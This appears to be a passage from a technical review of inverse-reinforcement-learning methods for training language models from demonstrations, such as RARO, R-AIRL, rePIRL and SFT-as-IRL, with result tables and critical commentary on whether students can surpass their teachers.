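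They tested RARO on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In Countdown, the model must combine four whole numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of varied mathematics problems. For poetry, GPT-5 wrote a short prompt to fit each of about 40,000 published poems, and the original poem served as the expert's answer. GPT-5 also judged the results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers or, for poetry, the percentage of comparisons that the model won against the human poem:

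| Task and model size | Starting model | SFT | RARO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7B | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

RARO beat SFT in every comparison but never matched RLVR. It came closest on Countdown, where it achieved 94% of RLVR's improvement over the starting model, compared with 55–60% on DeepMath. RARO's critic probably gave more useful feedback on Countdown because its answers can be checked with simple arithmetic, whereas checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem again.

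On the two mathematics tasks, no model could have surpassed the demonstrator, because the demonstrator was right by construction. GPT-5 wrote the Countdown demonstrations, and Cai and colleagues discarded every problem it failed to solve. For DeepMath, the demonstrations were the reference answers.

In poetry, the closest recent counterpart to the summarisation and WebGPT tests, the model lost three out of four comparisons. It did much better than SFT but fell well short of the human poets. The test may be somewhat harsh, because the poems came from the Poetry Foundation's collection and GPT-5 may have recognised some of them. It was also lenient, because each prompt described a poem that its author had written without any prompt.

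SFT was a weak baseline here. Cai and colleagues removed DeepMath's worked solutions, so SFT learned to produce answers without learning how to reach them, while RARO could use up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. When limited to 256 tokens on Countdown, RARO scored 33.1%, below SFT's 40.7%. Much of RARO's advantage therefore comes from learning to use the extra reasoning, which in Countdown meant trying combinations and discarding those that failed.

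The critic must also keep detecting tricks the policy used earlier, so half of its training examples come from a store of the policy's past answers. Without that store, the policy cycled through ways of fooling the critic, training collapsed, and the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with SFT.

### Using the expert's final answer as a key

R-AIRL has a similar loop but sorts its training data differently. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worried that a classifier trained to separate the expert from the policy would learn to recognise the expert's style. They therefore put some of the policy's own work on the expert's side:

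1. The policy writes eight solutions to each problem.
2. The program labels a solution good if its final answer matches the expert's, and bad otherwise. The expert's solutions count as good. Copies of them with deliberate errors, such as a flipped plus sign, count as bad.
3. A classifier learns to estimate the probability D, at each token, that the solution is good.
4. The policy trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), and the loop begins again.

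R-AIRL uses AIRL's reward formula, but its classifier is an ordinary one that does not contain the policy's own probabilities. In GAIL, once the policy writes like the expert, such a classifier can no longer tell the two apart. R-AIRL's labels depend on the final answer, so its classifier can still separate good solutions from bad ones at that point.

Sorting by answers raised accuracy from 31% to 56% in a test with a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with human-written solutions. The lower figure is for a version that labelled all the policy's solutions bad instead of counting those with matching answers as good. The deliberate errors made the reward better at picking out correct solutions but barely changed the policy's accuracy.

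R-AIRL uses the expert's final answers as an answer key instead of a separate verifier. When the expert's answer is right, the policy's solutions are labelled as a verifier would label them, but when it is wrong, correct solutions are labelled bad. Suppose an expert answers 80% of questions correctly. A student that answered every question correctly would have a fifth of its solutions labelled bad, while a student that copied the expert's mistakes would have none. The classifier might still learn to favour sound reasoning if the expert's errors were rare and unsystematic, but the labels do not reward the student for correcting the expert.

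Fanconi and colleagues trained three models on GSM8K, on MMLU-Pro, which has difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and on MedReason, which has medical exam questions. Language models wrote the demonstrations for the last two. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly. The R-AIRL column is for the version that scores only the end of each solution, which was usually the best:

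| Test and model | SFT | R-AIRL | Reward for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| MedReason, Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
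| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of the nine comparisons, but nearly all of the improvement was on GSM8K. The two methods were level on average across the other six. Training on a reward for correct answers was better in all nine. The comparison omits the starting models' scores, so the GSM8K result is hard to interpret. R-AIRL may have taught the models a lot, or SFT on short human solutions may have damaged skills they already had.

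It also leaves out the demonstrators' scores, so the results show that R-AIRL outperformed SFT on most tests, but not whether it outperformed a demonstrator. On GSM8K it probably could not have, because an answer counts as correct if it matches the human solution.

The learned reward was also useful after training. Fanconi and colleagues had each trained model write 16 solutions per question and kept the one with the highest reward. This beat choosing randomly from the same 16 in 26 of 27 cases. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 62.1%. As in WebGPT, the same model wrote the answers for both methods, so the improvement came from the reward.

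A version that scores every token or every fifteenth token could also help find mistakes. The researchers took correct GSM8K solutions, inserted one arithmetic error into each, and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. In the best case, the drop came within seven tokens of the error 86.1% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. These errors closely resembled the ones the classifier had trained on, so it might do worse on mistakes that models make on their own. Training with a score for every token was also riskier, and cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K to 38.4%.

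### Adding a learned reward to a verifier

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combine a learned reward with a verifiable one in *rePIRL*. They sampled 7,000 mathematics and 7,000 coding problems and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write four solutions to each. During training, the policy writes its own solutions and a verifier checks them. The reward model then learns to score Claude's solutions and the policy's correct ones above the policy's incorrect ones. The policy trains mostly on the verifier's reward, with the learned reward added at a weight of 0.05 or 0.1.

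As in the sampling version of maximum-entropy IRL, the reward model's training weights each failed solution by exp(R)/π, where R is the solution's learned reward and π is the policy's probability of writing it. A failed solution that the reward model rates highly therefore has a large influence on training, and its reward falls quickly.

The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests and two coding tests. "Verifier only" is the same reinforcement learning algorithm without Claude's solutions:

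| Starting model and subject | Before training | SFT | Verifier only | SFT, then verifier | rePIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 28.4 | 20.6 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, coding | 22.5 | 21.4 | 24.1 | 21.6 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 30.5 | 25.7 | 38.4 | 34.7 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, coding | 34.0 | 31.5 | 35.5 | 35.3 | 39.8 |

SFT on Claude's solutions made both models worse at both subjects, so even the models without this training outperform the SFT models. The comparison with the verifier is more informative. Copying Claude's solutions before training with the verifier hurt the model, but using them to shape a reward helped.

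However, the improvement over the verifier alone is modest. The paper reports a gain of 2.8 points for the smaller model in mathematics, but the difference between its scores is 1.8. Of that, 1.3 points come from the 2024 AIME competition, which has only 30 problems. The scores of 10.0% and 3.3% on it correspond to three correct answers and one. The larger model's 4.3-point improvement in coding is more convincing.

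Wu and colleagues also removed the verifier's reward from the policy's training. The smaller model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from 46.0% to 59.6%, above the 52.0% achieved with SFT but below the 63.6% achieved with the verifier alone. In another test, they froze the reward model and used it to train a new copy of Qwen3-4B on a different set of mathematics problems. The new model did about as well as one trained with a verifier. Many frozen rewards have done worse in games and robotics, though the new model started from the same checkpoint as the original and trained on similar problems.

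None of this shows a student surpassing Claude, because the comparison omits Claude's own test scores. The learned reward might help a student do so, since it credits the policy's correct solutions even when Claude failed. That credit depends on the verifier, which provides information that the demonstrations do not contain.

### The reward inside a fine-tuned model

SFT may itself produce a reward. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that SFT is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning when text is generated token by token without discounting. This is less surprising given AIRL, because AIRL's reward ends up as the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities, which SFT estimates directly.

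A model that trained on this logarithm alone would learn to write short answers. Every token has a probability below 1, so its logarithm is negative and each extra token costs reward. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an earlier version of the model, saved halfway through fine-tuning:

reward for a token = log π_final − log π_halfway.

A token earns a positive reward if the second half of fine-tuning made it more likely. The method then uses this reward to train the fine-tuned model further by reinforcement learning, with the same prompts as before and no new human judgements.

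For the robot crossing the room, suppose that a model starts by choosing all three routes equally often, and that halfway through fine-tuning its probabilities are midway between those and the demonstrator's. The rewards are then:

| Demonstrator | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30 | −0.05 | Unboundedly low |
| Q | −0.77 | −0.05 | 0.25 |

The new agent continues in the direction fine-tuning was moving it, which leads to the fast route for Q and the slow one for P. D-REX extrapolates in much the same way from a noisy clone to a clean one. Both methods work if the demonstrator lies in a good direction from the starting point.

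For language models, that condition is often plausible, because an untrained model may ramble or ignore the request and fine-tuning teaches it not to. Li and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 answers, many of them written by other language models, and then applied their method. GPT-4o compared the results with the fine-tuned model's answers. These are the percentages of wins on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, where 50% means no improvement on SFT:

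| Starting model | Li and colleagues' reward | Same reward, given once per answer | Without the halfway model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62.5 | 60.3 | 46.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.2 | 54.6 | 44.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7 | 49.8 | 40.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.9 | 58.0 | 48.1 |

Subtracting the halfway model was essential. Scoring each token separately made a large difference only for Mistral. On two other sets of requests, the full method won 57.3% to 66.8% of comparisons with SFT.

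These results show that SFT had not extracted everything useful from the demonstrations. GPT-4o never compared the new models' answers with the demonstrators', so the results don't establish which were better. The win rates also aren't adjusted for answer length, which accounted for part of the advantage in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment.

The paper gives a condition under which training on an inaccurate reward is still guaranteed to improve true performance. The true return rises if the learned return rises by more than 2H times the largest error in any token's reward, where H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens. If H is 300 and the largest error is 0.01, the learned return has to rise by more than 6 for the guarantee to apply. Like the similar bound for D-REX, this condition is hard to check in practice.

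### Students that pass their teachers

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger model, the teacher. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) repeats the common view that a student cannot outperform its teacher. One exception is the chess models that played better than the players they learned from by averaging out those players' mistakes.

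Pretraining can also help a model surpass its teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model. On language tasks, the student clearly outperformed its teacher. With an extra loss term that let its predictions stay confident when they differed from the labels, it came close to GPT-3.5. GPT-4 could already do much of what these tasks required, and the labels mainly indicated which task to do. The training did not involve recovering a reward, so a pretrained student can surpass a weak teacher without inverse reinforcement learning.

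When the teacher is the stronger model, the student needs a signal that can tell when the teacher is wrong. A verifier can do this, since it rewards a correct answer whether or not the teacher found it. But the student must sometimes produce a correct answer before there is anything to reward. Deng and colleagues show how restrictive this is. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,000 hard mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model, and averaged its scores on four competition-level tests:

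| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| SFT on R1's full reasoning | 16.6 |
| RLVR | 24.5 |
| Similarity to R1's steps | 27.6 |
| Similarity to R1's steps, then RLVR | 28.3 |

The similarity reward is a fixed formula, not a learned one. The program splits each of R1's solutions into steps. The student is given the problem and the steps so far, generates its own reasoning, and writes the next step. Its reward is 2M/T, where M is the length of the passages that match R1's step and T is the combined length of the two steps. If the student writes 30 characters, R1 wrote 20, and 15 of them match, the reward is 0.6. The student gets partial credit even on problems it cannot solve, which is why it improved where RLVR did not.

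This reward reaches its maximum of 1 only when the student reproduces R1's step exactly, so a better step in different words scores lower. The reward can bring a weak student closer to the teacher, but any incentive to surpass the teacher must come from the verifier in the second stage, which added 0.7 points here. The experiment shows how a teacher can help a student learn from hard problems, but Deng and colleagues don't report R1's scores on these tests, so whether the student could eventually surpass R1 remains open.
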